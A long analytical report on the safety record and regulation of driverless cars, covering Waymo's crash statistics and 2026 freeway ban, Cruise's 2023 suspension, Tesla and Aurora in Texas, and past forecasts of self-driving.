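The rule works because drivers who average three events over a given distance will have none about 5% of the time. If we see none, we can be 95% confident that the true average is below three.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning to estimate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. It took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had almost reached 275 million miles by June 2026, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million, and three to about 710 million. Waymo adds roughly 200 million miles a year at its current pace, so it could pass even the higher figure in 2028 if no more deaths occurred.

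Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if the company's software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause now, but they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

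### Freeways, snow and other companies

All these comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo had driven few miles on them even before it suspended freeway trips, and a car that is safe at 25 mph could still handle merging or a stopped lorry badly at 65 mph. The crash data also come from places with hardly any snow. The human benchmark leaves out snow too, so the comparison is fair to Waymo, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform on a winter road.

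The results also may not hold in a new city, and Waymo's published comparison covers only five areas, far fewer than the company now serves.

The evidence is weakest for companies other than Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies, including Tesla. Waymo's record can't be used to estimate their safety, because companies use different sensors and software and may differ greatly in safety. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used early data that California had required companies to submit and found that Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though neither company had yet driven much more than a million driverless miles.

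## What had failed when regulators stopped driverless cars

Crash records leave out much of what has worried regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, stopped Cruise's entire driverless service in October 2023 and Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. These orders were political obstacles if the cars already drove well enough, but if the DMV was responding to something the cars could not do, the obstacle was at least partly scientific.

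### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent reported in January 2024 that the woman's legs had stayed in view of a side camera. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person. It also misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, and it was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

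Pulling over is usually sensible, so Cruise's car followed a reasonable rule after misjudging what had just happened.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The company estimated that with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so they could easily have driven that far without revealing the fault. At that rate, a fleet that drove 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks.

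Cruise's handling of the crash did as much damage as the fault. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise's directors. Staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead anyone in the meetings, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

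On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city two days later. It eventually paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

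The technical fault and the loss of trust needed different remedies. Engineers changed the faulty response within weeks, but Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver. If the fault had been the only obstacle, the cars should have returned to service after the repair.

The rest of the obstacle, though, was only partly political. Regulators rely on a company's own reports to judge whether a repair works, so a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash makes its other evidence less useful too. The repair also didn't show that the cars were good enough in other respects. In August 2023 the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise's early crash rate in San Francisco was higher than Waymo's. The last obstacle was cost. General Motors might have kept funding Cruise if Cruise had kept its permits, but the reasons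 it gave for stopping would have applied to a trusted company too.

### Waymo in closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and five months later its cars began driving into roadworks. The company described the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice a manufacturer files when recalling vehicles over a safety defect. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the dates of the later incidents, taken from a second notice filed in November.

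| 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software by 29 June |
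| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its freeway operation on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entered closed lanes | California banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide |

Five of the six entries in Phoenix happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run the same software, so several cars that reach the same closure may make the same mistake. The 24 entries could therefore involve far fewer than 24 closures.

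Waymo's June notice gave two possible causes for the May entries, and both may have contributed. The software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, which would be a failure of perception. It may also have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, in which case the car could have detected the cones and still driven between them.

The June update addressed both causes. It made the cars better at recognising roadworks, ranked roadworks above other freeway hazards and made a car slow down when it might be inside them. Waymo also used better information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Passengers could take freeway trips again from 29 July, at first only in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Engadget also reported that the company extended its Californian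 service area a month later.

Eight cars had entered closed lanes by 6 November, when Waymo made an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). But three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. These were apparently not the three cars that the DMV mentioned when it explained its ban, since Kelety reports that those entered roadworks on 5 November. They were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

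The DMV's other example was a police traffic break, which a car can track perfectly and still misinterpret. On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol cars conducting one, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other unusual road situations. The DMV will then decide whether driverless freeway service can resume, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction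 zone incidents*. The order did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets, so it was much narrower than the suspension of Cruise.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and included both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so newer equipment had not removed the fault.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. It had recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A crash report from Austin, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, seems to describe the same event and lists a speed of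 8 mph, property damage and no injuries. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, too recently to show whether it works.

The freeway fault had no such correction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo said on 20 November it was still working on a remedy. The temporary measure was to keep driverless cars off freeways altogether. California's ban was still in force after the two recalls, when SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* appeared.

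### Was the freeway ban a response to a defect?

The repeated failures are the best evidence that the obstacle was scientific. Waymo tried three times between April and November to keep its cars out of freeway roadworks while still running on freeways. Each time, cars entered closed lanes again. The failures involved different scenes, from ramp signs in Phoenix to rows of cones in California, as one would expect if engineers had corrected particular cases without enabling the software to recognize closures reliably. The long-tail argument describes this problem in rare situations, but freeway roadworks are not rare.

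The missing remedy is weaker evidence so far. Waymo's first notice to NHTSA of the earlier recall, on 17 June, had no finished remedy either, and every affected car had one 12 days later. It would be stronger evidence if the remedy were still missing in spring 2027. The June remedy also shows that even a finished remedy doesn't prove much until the cars have encountered a lot of roadworks.

Waymo's decisions outside California support the same conclusion. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the California DMV has no authority. It may have done so partly to reassure other regulators, or because a crash after a public warning would be very hard to defend in court. Still, Waymo chose to stop rides that those states allowed.

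One argument that the ban was political is that none of the 11 entries in October and November caused a collision or injury. Waymo's crashes per million miles were also falling when the order came, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A regulator that counted only crashes might not have acted. Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, sometimes drunk and sometimes fatally, and no state bans all human drivers from its freeways in response.

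But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence of how dangerous each one was. Even if nearly one entry in four ended in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but cars that entered the same closure faced similar conditions, so the true uncertainty is larger. A collision could also cause severe harm, since people may be working on foot in a closed freeway lane and a car may arrive at full speed.

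Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't cover freeways, so it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers there. A fair test for roadworks would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per mile of freeway, and how many of those entries hurt someone. Without that comparison, neither the DMV nor Waymo has shown whether the cars handle freeway roadworks as safely as people do.

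Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees a more general problem with relying on past mileage. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove those miles. He also thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. If regulators adopted that standard, they would keep some life-saving cars off the road. The DMV's published conditions do not require it.

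A better objection to the ban is that it covers every freeway at every hour. A narrower order could have kept the cars away from known roadworks and allowed other trips. Some passengers who lose their freeway rides will travel with human drivers instead, and others will face longer trips on city streets. But Waymo had just tried a similar measure. Its change of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars entered closed lanes within three days. Roadworks also appear and move without warning, so a list of planned closures will always miss some.

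The fault was probably the binding obstacle on Californian freeways in November 2026. The earlier test for such orders is whether a repair would end the restriction if the regulator's standard stayed the same, and the DMV says it will reconsider once Waymo has shown that its corrections work. The ban was also holding back deployment, in the sense that Waymo might well have resumed freeway rides with the same software if the DMV had lifted the ban the next day, as it had been running them until then. The fault would no longer count as the binding obstacle if Waymo's cars handled roadworks reliably through a long period of supervised testing and the DMV still refused to let them return.

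### Other failures that came back

Waymo's trouble with school buses began when a software update on 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. The software tries not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo corrected the fault between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No car hit anyone, but one allegedly drove past a bus in Austin while a student was still crossing the road.

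Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). By 1 December, Austin's school district had recorded another violation, the 20th of the school year. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while pupils got on and off buses, but the company refused (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)).

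The first fix evidently failed. Most of the known violations came after Waymo installed it, so in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether it had been adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later changes may have worked, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation.

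The school-bus fault resembles Cruise's in that software meant to keep the car out of other people's way moved it when it should have stayed still. Engineers can't solve this just by making cars stop whenever the software's confidence is low, because stopped cars also cause problems.

Those problems appeared in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals. But some cars waited for remote assistants to confirm that they could go, and requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer. The stopped cars blocked streets that were already congested, and Waymo suspended its service. It promised an update to help the cars cross dark intersections more decisively during power cuts.

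That update has had no good public test, since one would require another large power cut. The wider problem of many cars stopping at once remained on 4 July 2026, when disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion around the city's fireworks, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

Flooded roads produced the opposite error. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car that had detected water too deep to cross might slow down but keep going. All the affected cars had an interim remedy by the time of the filing on 6 May. The same month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. An interim remedy can reduce the risk without showing that the cars can judge which water is safe to drive through.

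No general fix has reliably stopped driverless cars from interfering at emergency scenes. NHTSA was still complaining of interference in July 2026, and one Waymo drove through the middle of a police standoff. Waymo's June update improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles, but the improvement applied when a car detected that it might be in roadworks. On 6 November, one of its taxis tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on an open freeway.

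## What happened where the law allowed driverless cars, and where it did not

California's orders of 2023 and 2026 stopped cars that were already on the road. Laws can also keep driverless cars off the road from the start. Each US state decides for itself whether a vehicle may run without a driver, so comparing states gives a rough idea of how much such laws matter.

If a state allows driverless cars and none arrive for years, something other than that state's law was keeping them away. The cars may drive badly or cost too much, or companies may fear losing lawsuits, since a state's permission does not protect them from being sued. If a company already runs driverless cars in several cities and another city refuses it permission, the law is probably what is keeping its cars out of that city now.

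### Years of delay in permissive states

| Place | When the law first allowed driverless operation | First driverless service for the public | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018, by governor's order | October 2020 (Waymo) | Waymo kept employees at the wheel |
| Texas | September 2017, by statute | Around the end of 2022 (Cruise); March 2025 (Waymo) | No company was ready, and the leaders started elsewhere |
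| California | April 2018, by DMV regulations | February 2022 (Cruise, free rides) | Companies were still testing, then waited some months for permits |
| New York | Not yet | None | The law requires a human driver |
| Washington, D.C. | Not yet | None | The law allows only tests with a human driver |

Arizona had no rule against driverless cars even before the governor's order, and Waymo was testing a few near Phoenix by late 2017. Waymo began charging passengers in December 2018, but nearly all of those rides had an employee behind the wheel, which Arizona did not require. The pandemic interrupted the service in 2020, but that explains at most a few months of the delay in removing those employees.

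Texas waited longer for driverless taxis, although its law was at least as permissive and barred cities from adding their own rules. For about five years, no company opened a driverless taxi service in Austin, Dallas or Houston, though any company with a suitable car could have.

California's rules were much harder to satisfy. The DMV licenses the cars, the utilities commission licenses passenger service, and a company needs separate permits for testing and for full service. Yet San Franciscans could ride in driverless cars before Texans could. Cruise waited about seven months, from November 2021 to June 2022, for the last permit it needed to charge fares. The permit came four years after the rules changed, but Cruise didn't apply until more than three of those years had passed.

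Strict rules haven't kept California's fleet small either. Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco and Los Angeles had more than 2,100 Waymos in September 2026. At the start of October, Texas had authorised 1,154 in the whole state, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

### What could distort the comparison

Companies chose their first cities deliberately. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain as well as a welcoming government, so its early start may owe as much to the weather as to the law. Arizona is therefore poor evidence that permissive laws speed up deployment. The evidence from the delay is no weaker, though, because a company that needed two and a half years in such an easy place to drive would presumably have needed longer in a harder one.

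A more serious problem with comparing states is that a ban in one can slow deployment in another. Investors decide how much to spend on driverless cars based on the whole market, which is smaller if New York and Boston are closed. Such laws could have delayed the cars in Texas too, and a comparison between states would miss that effect. The effect probably wasn't large enough to explain the whole delay, since General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on Cruise while those cities were closed, but nobody has measured it.

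The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of a ban. Formosa Deportiva reports that Waymo plans to enter 15 more American markets. If Waymo is short of cars and one city bans them, it will send those cars to the next city on its list. The ban then keeps driverless cars out of that city but doesn't change the number in the country.

### The refusal in Washington, D.C.

Washington is the clearest case of the law keeping out a company that wants to launch a driverless service. Waymo had hoped to start there in 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC bill would allow self-driving rideshare vehicles like Waymo*. By July it had driven more than 300,000 test miles in the city with employees at the wheel. It had also committed tens of millions of dollars to service centres and charging sites in two wards, as WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) reported from a council hearing. That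 investment suggests Waymo believes its cars can drive themselves there.

D.C. Council member Charles Allen introduced a bill in May 2026 to allow driverless services. Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026) lists the bill's original terms, including a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit, a tax of 15 cents a mile, a limit of 200 vehicles per company and a ban on paid rides before 2028.

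The fees were less severe than they look. A permit lasted three years, so $6 million spread over 200 cars comes to about $27 per car per day, or $1.44 a ride at 19 rides a day. The mileage tax adds $1.50 to a ten-mile ride. Waymo's average fare in the San Francisco Bay Area is roughly $10 more than the direct cost in the earlier worked example, and the two charges together would take about $3 of that. The limit on vehicles mattered more, because with 200 cars Waymo could provide only about 3,800 rides a day, however many people wanted one.

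Allen's final version kept that limit and added a limit of 800 vehicles across all companies. It also gave Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. Companies would first have tested cars without drivers and then moved to a limited passenger service by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. The bill failed in committee on a 3–3 vote in November 2026.

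The opponents worried about jobs and about whether the technology was ready. Zachary Parker said he supported bringing the cars to the city but was concerned about existing jobs, according to Ibrahim's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. Improving Waymo's driving would not remove that objection. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the technology was "still in the test phase" and that the city could not be a guinea pig, as Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reported. Those who voted no also wanted more work on how the cars would cope with motorcades, protests and pedestrians. Better evidence about the cars might answer the concerns about readiness.

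Even if the bill had passed, nobody in Washington would have paid for a driverless ride in 2027. The existing ban is the obstacle there, and both sides were prepared to keep it for at least another year.

New York is a less certain case. Its law forbids driverless taxis, and legislation to change this stalled in 2026. But New York City has denser traffic and harder winters than the cities where Waymo has its longest record. Waymo could probably serve parts of the city for most of the year, though it has no driverless record there to prove it.

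### Tesla in Texas

Tesla is a good test of what a company does where the law allows driverless cars. It mass-produces its own cars, and it opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, nearly eight years after Texas legalised driverless operation. Each car still carried an employee who could intervene, usually in the front passenger seat, although Texas law did not require one.

Tesla removed the first monitors about seven months later. Its safety report counts miles without a monitor from 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) from Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla. Tesla expanded slowly at first. Texas now requires companies to register their driverless vehicles, and the register listed only 42 Teslas when it became public in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock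 flip* (2026). The fleet then grew quickly, as this table of counts from Teslarati and Formosa Deportiva shows.

| Teslas on the Texas register, 2026 | Model Y | Cybercab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Not given | Not given | 42 |
| 2 October | 420 | 169 | 589 |
| 10 November | 729 | 573 | 1,302 |
| 17 November | 734 | 773 | 1,507 |

The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi that Tesla introduced in Austin in September. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over.

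Tesla doesn't publish how many cars carry passengers without a monitor, and a registered car may not be in use. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 29 November the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Riders probably missed some, and some they logged may no longer be in service. A reasonable guess is that several hundred Cybercabs were running, plus an unknown number of Model Ys.

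Tesla reported 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas up to 18 October, and more than that in Austin, so the total was over 1.2 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two days.

Tesla most likely had so few driverless cars in May 2026 because its software was not reliable enough, or because the company was not yet sure that it was. Neither the law nor the price of a Model Y can explain the small number. The law didn't cause the later growth either, since Texas had just made its rules slightly stricter by requiring registration.

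Crash reports suggest that Tesla had reason to be cautious. The company reported 14 crashes in Austin between the launch and January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) counts nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. It compares this with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, a figure that allows for unreported crashes.

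The comparison with human drivers is unfair to Tesla because companies' reports include minor bumps, so Waymo is a better comparison. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 372 driverless incidents, or one every 134,000 miles, under the older rule that covered almost any contact. Tesla reported incidents more than twice as often, although it had a narrower duty to report and an employee aboard who could prevent some of them. Tesla's rate is uncertain because it is based on only nine crashes, but even at the favourable end of the 95% interval it would be one every 122,000 miles. The two companies drove in different places, and Tesla's mileage is approximate, so this is only moderate evidence that Tesla's cars were worse.

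The record without monitors is harder to judge. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla claimed in July 2026 that its cars had driven more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents". The claim means little without a definition of "notable". Even if it meant no crashes at all, the true crash rate could be as high as one every 127,000 miles, by the rule of three.

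Tesla's Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months, according to a count by the news site Electrek, cited in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two that injured people happened in faster trials with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Low-speed crashes rarely hurt anyone, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate the Cybercab's crash rate without its mileage.

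Remote operators may also do some of the driving. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and questions whether the cars are Level 4. That depends on whether the operators advised the cars, which Level 4 allows, or drove them.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

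Freight companies had the same freedom in Texas from 2017 but took even longer to use it. Aurora ran its first trucks without a driver in April 2025, between Dallas and Houston. Six months later it had five driverless trucks in regular service, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025).

Most of that early service was not strictly driverless. Texas did not require an observer in the driver's seat, but soon after the launch Paccar, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put one there because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive. It planned to remove the observer only when it had new hardware on another maker's trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025). Aurora (2026) announced in July that those trucks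 were running with nobody behind the wheel.

Aurora (2026) reported that bad weather had also constrained its driverless operations in Texas, about 40% of the time in 2025. Early in 2026 it released software that could handle rain, fog and strong wind. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) shows that in May the company was still preparing a release for heavier rain and for the full range of highway roadworks, the same kind of scene that Waymo's cars had failed to handle.

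By October, Aurora was limited mainly by production. It had built just over 20 of its new trucks and still expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. To build the other 180 in nine weeks, it would have needed to start making 20 a week immediately, but it didn't expect to reach that rate until early December. Late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

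One legal rule that did matter requires the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to set out warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. In October 2026 the federal agency that regulates trucking let companies with Level 4 trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line, which an association of independent truckers publishes, links Aurora's large growth forecasts to this decision. But Aurora had already forecast more than 200 trucks in its May letter, and it had received approval for its own warning device a year earlier. The lack of this exemption may therefore not have held back a fleet of five trucks, even if a fleet of thousands would need it.

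By April 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered more than 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that Aurora attributed to its system. That record is promising, but the mileage is too low to prove much about serious crashes.

California barred heavy driverless trucks until 2026. In August, days after the Teamsters sued to repeal the new rules, the state issued its first permits to test the trucks with a driver aboard, to Aurora and its rival Kodiak, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). As long as Aurora could run only five trucks in Texas, California's ban probably kept very few off the road. If Aurora really has hundreds in 2027, losing access to California would matter much more.

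### What federal law controls

States decide whether a vehicle may run without a driver, but the federal government decides what equipment a new vehicle must have. Its safety standards are written for human drivers, who need a brake pedal, mirrors and a switch for the turn signals. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards. A manufacturer that wants to leave out required equipment can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

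These rules don't limit Waymo, because its taxis keep their steering wheels and pedals. They contributed to the end of the Origin, a van that General Motors designed for Cruise with neither. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2022, still had none when it shelved the van in 2024, and gave regulatory uncertainty as one of its reasons. Cruise planned to use an ordinary car instead, so the federal standards affected the design of its taxi but did not prevent it from running one.

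Tesla is testing what the standards allow. After Tesla launched the Cybercab, NHTSA asked the company to show that the car complies with them, and later gave it more time to answer. The number of Cybercabs on the Texas register rose by 534 between 10 and 29 November. If NHTSA decided that the car needed an exemption, Tesla would reach the exemption limit of 2,500 cars within months, even at half that pace.

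The agency is also rewriting the standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive, and it plans to consider mirrors next, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A proposal that autumn would remove the requirement for manual turn-signal and headlight controls and let manufacturers fit cyan lamps to show that a computer is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The public had until 26 November to comment. If NHTSA completes these changes, the cap will matter much less, because a car that meets the standards needs no exemption.

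Federal rules have set almost no standards for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to introduce tests of what he calls "behavioral competencies" by January 2029, when the president's term ends. He told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carries, that manufacturers should be able to tell for certain whether a vehicle passes. Such tests could make companies more confident about expanding, but they could keep cars that run legally in Texas today off the road.

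Congress has done less. Neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor the companion measure that would raise the cap on exemptions has become law.

### Who should decide, the state or the city

California's cities cannot veto a driverless service. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the utilities commission's August 2026 decision opened San Diego and Sacramento to Waymo. If the state gave San Diego the authority over the cars that some of its officials want, the city might only keep them away from a stadium after a match, which would lose Waymo few rides, or it might exclude them from the centre altogether. For now the officials' request has no legal effect, so it does not hold back Waymo's service there.

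Ohio may settle the same question in the companies' favour. House Bill 1034 would allow vehicles with nobody aboard and stop cities and counties from banning them. Its sponsor is expected to reintroduce it in 2027, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*. The bill would require taxi companies to carry $1 million in insurance, a fifth of what Waymo already carries per car. Mike Maillis, a lawyer who supports the bill, told News 5 Cleveland that $1 million is too little. He also objects that injured people might have to prove a design flaw, and wants owners or manufacturers to be automatically liable.

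### China, Britain and Germany

In China, driverless taxis have official support and are cheap to build. Cities issue permits for particular areas, and the technology company Baidu began charging for rides in cars with no driver inside in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. In late 2025 it reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a week. Its newest taxi cost less than $30,000 to build, well under half the estimated price of Waymo's Ojai. Yet Baidu's cars also stay inside mapped areas and rely on remote assistance. If politics and cost were the only obstacles, China should have come closer than the United States to a car that can drive everywhere.

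Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027. It planned to offer permits for early taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026. In October 2026 London was still on Waymo's list of planned launches. The unfinished rules may explain some of the wait, but Waymo also had to adapt its cars to driving on the left.

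Germany acted earlier, with a law of July 2021 that allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads and more detailed rules in 2022. More than five years after the law passed, Waymo's launch in Munich was also still only planned. German law demands much more than Texan law. The federal motor authority has to approve the vehicle, the local authorities have to approve the area where it will run, and a qualified person has to supervise it remotely. A company could therefore be legally free to apply in Germany and still face years of work before carrying a passenger, so the German delay is weaker evidence than the Texan one that the technology was not ready.

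## How forecasts of self-driving cars have fared

Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, but no company offered rides in one there until about five years later. Many forecasters of the previous decade had expected the cars to be ready before the law allowed them. Their predictions are worth checking because many named an obstacle as well as a date, and a forecaster can be right about only one of the two.

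### Fourteen forecasts

Some of the best-known forecasts are known mainly from second-hand reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Driverless cars? Not so fast* (2013) attributes a forecast of "three to five years" to Google as a company and adds that Google was considering only the technology. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, takes Elon Musk's claims about Tesla from an article by the journalist Victor Luckerson. Luckerson's article also mentions that Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, hoped his son would never need a driving licence. Urmson had expressed that hope himself in a 2015 TED talk, when his son was 11.

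Other forecasters also put their predictions in writing. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane discussed driving in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. In 2010 Lee published the terms of a $500 bet with Ryan Avent, whose infant daughter would turn 16 in 2026. Rodney Brooks posted a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. An essay in Fortune (2016) predicted that politics would be the main delay. The venture capitalist Chopra agreed in *What's Taking So Long for Driverless Cars to Go Mainstream?* (2017), as did Bradley Tusk, whom Roberts interviewed.

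| Date | Forecast | Obstacle named | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane: it is hard to imagine finding the rules for turning left across traffic | Scientific | Wrong |
| November 2010 | Lee: in 2026 a person with no licence won't be able to nap in a driverless car from Washington to Philadelphia | Technology, then liability and regulators | Right |
| February 2013 | Google: the technology will be ready in three to five years | Reliability | Depends on the definition |
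| March 2015 | Urmson: his son won't need a licence at 16 | – | Missed |
| 2015 | Musk: "complete autonomy" by 2017, approval a year later | Regulators, for one year | Missed |
| February 2016 | Fortune: policy is the last major hurdle | Political | Wrong |
| May 2016 | Tusk: driverless cars will never work if they need permission town by town | Political | Wrong so far |
| August 2016 | Ford: a high-volume driverless taxi in 2021 | – | Missed |
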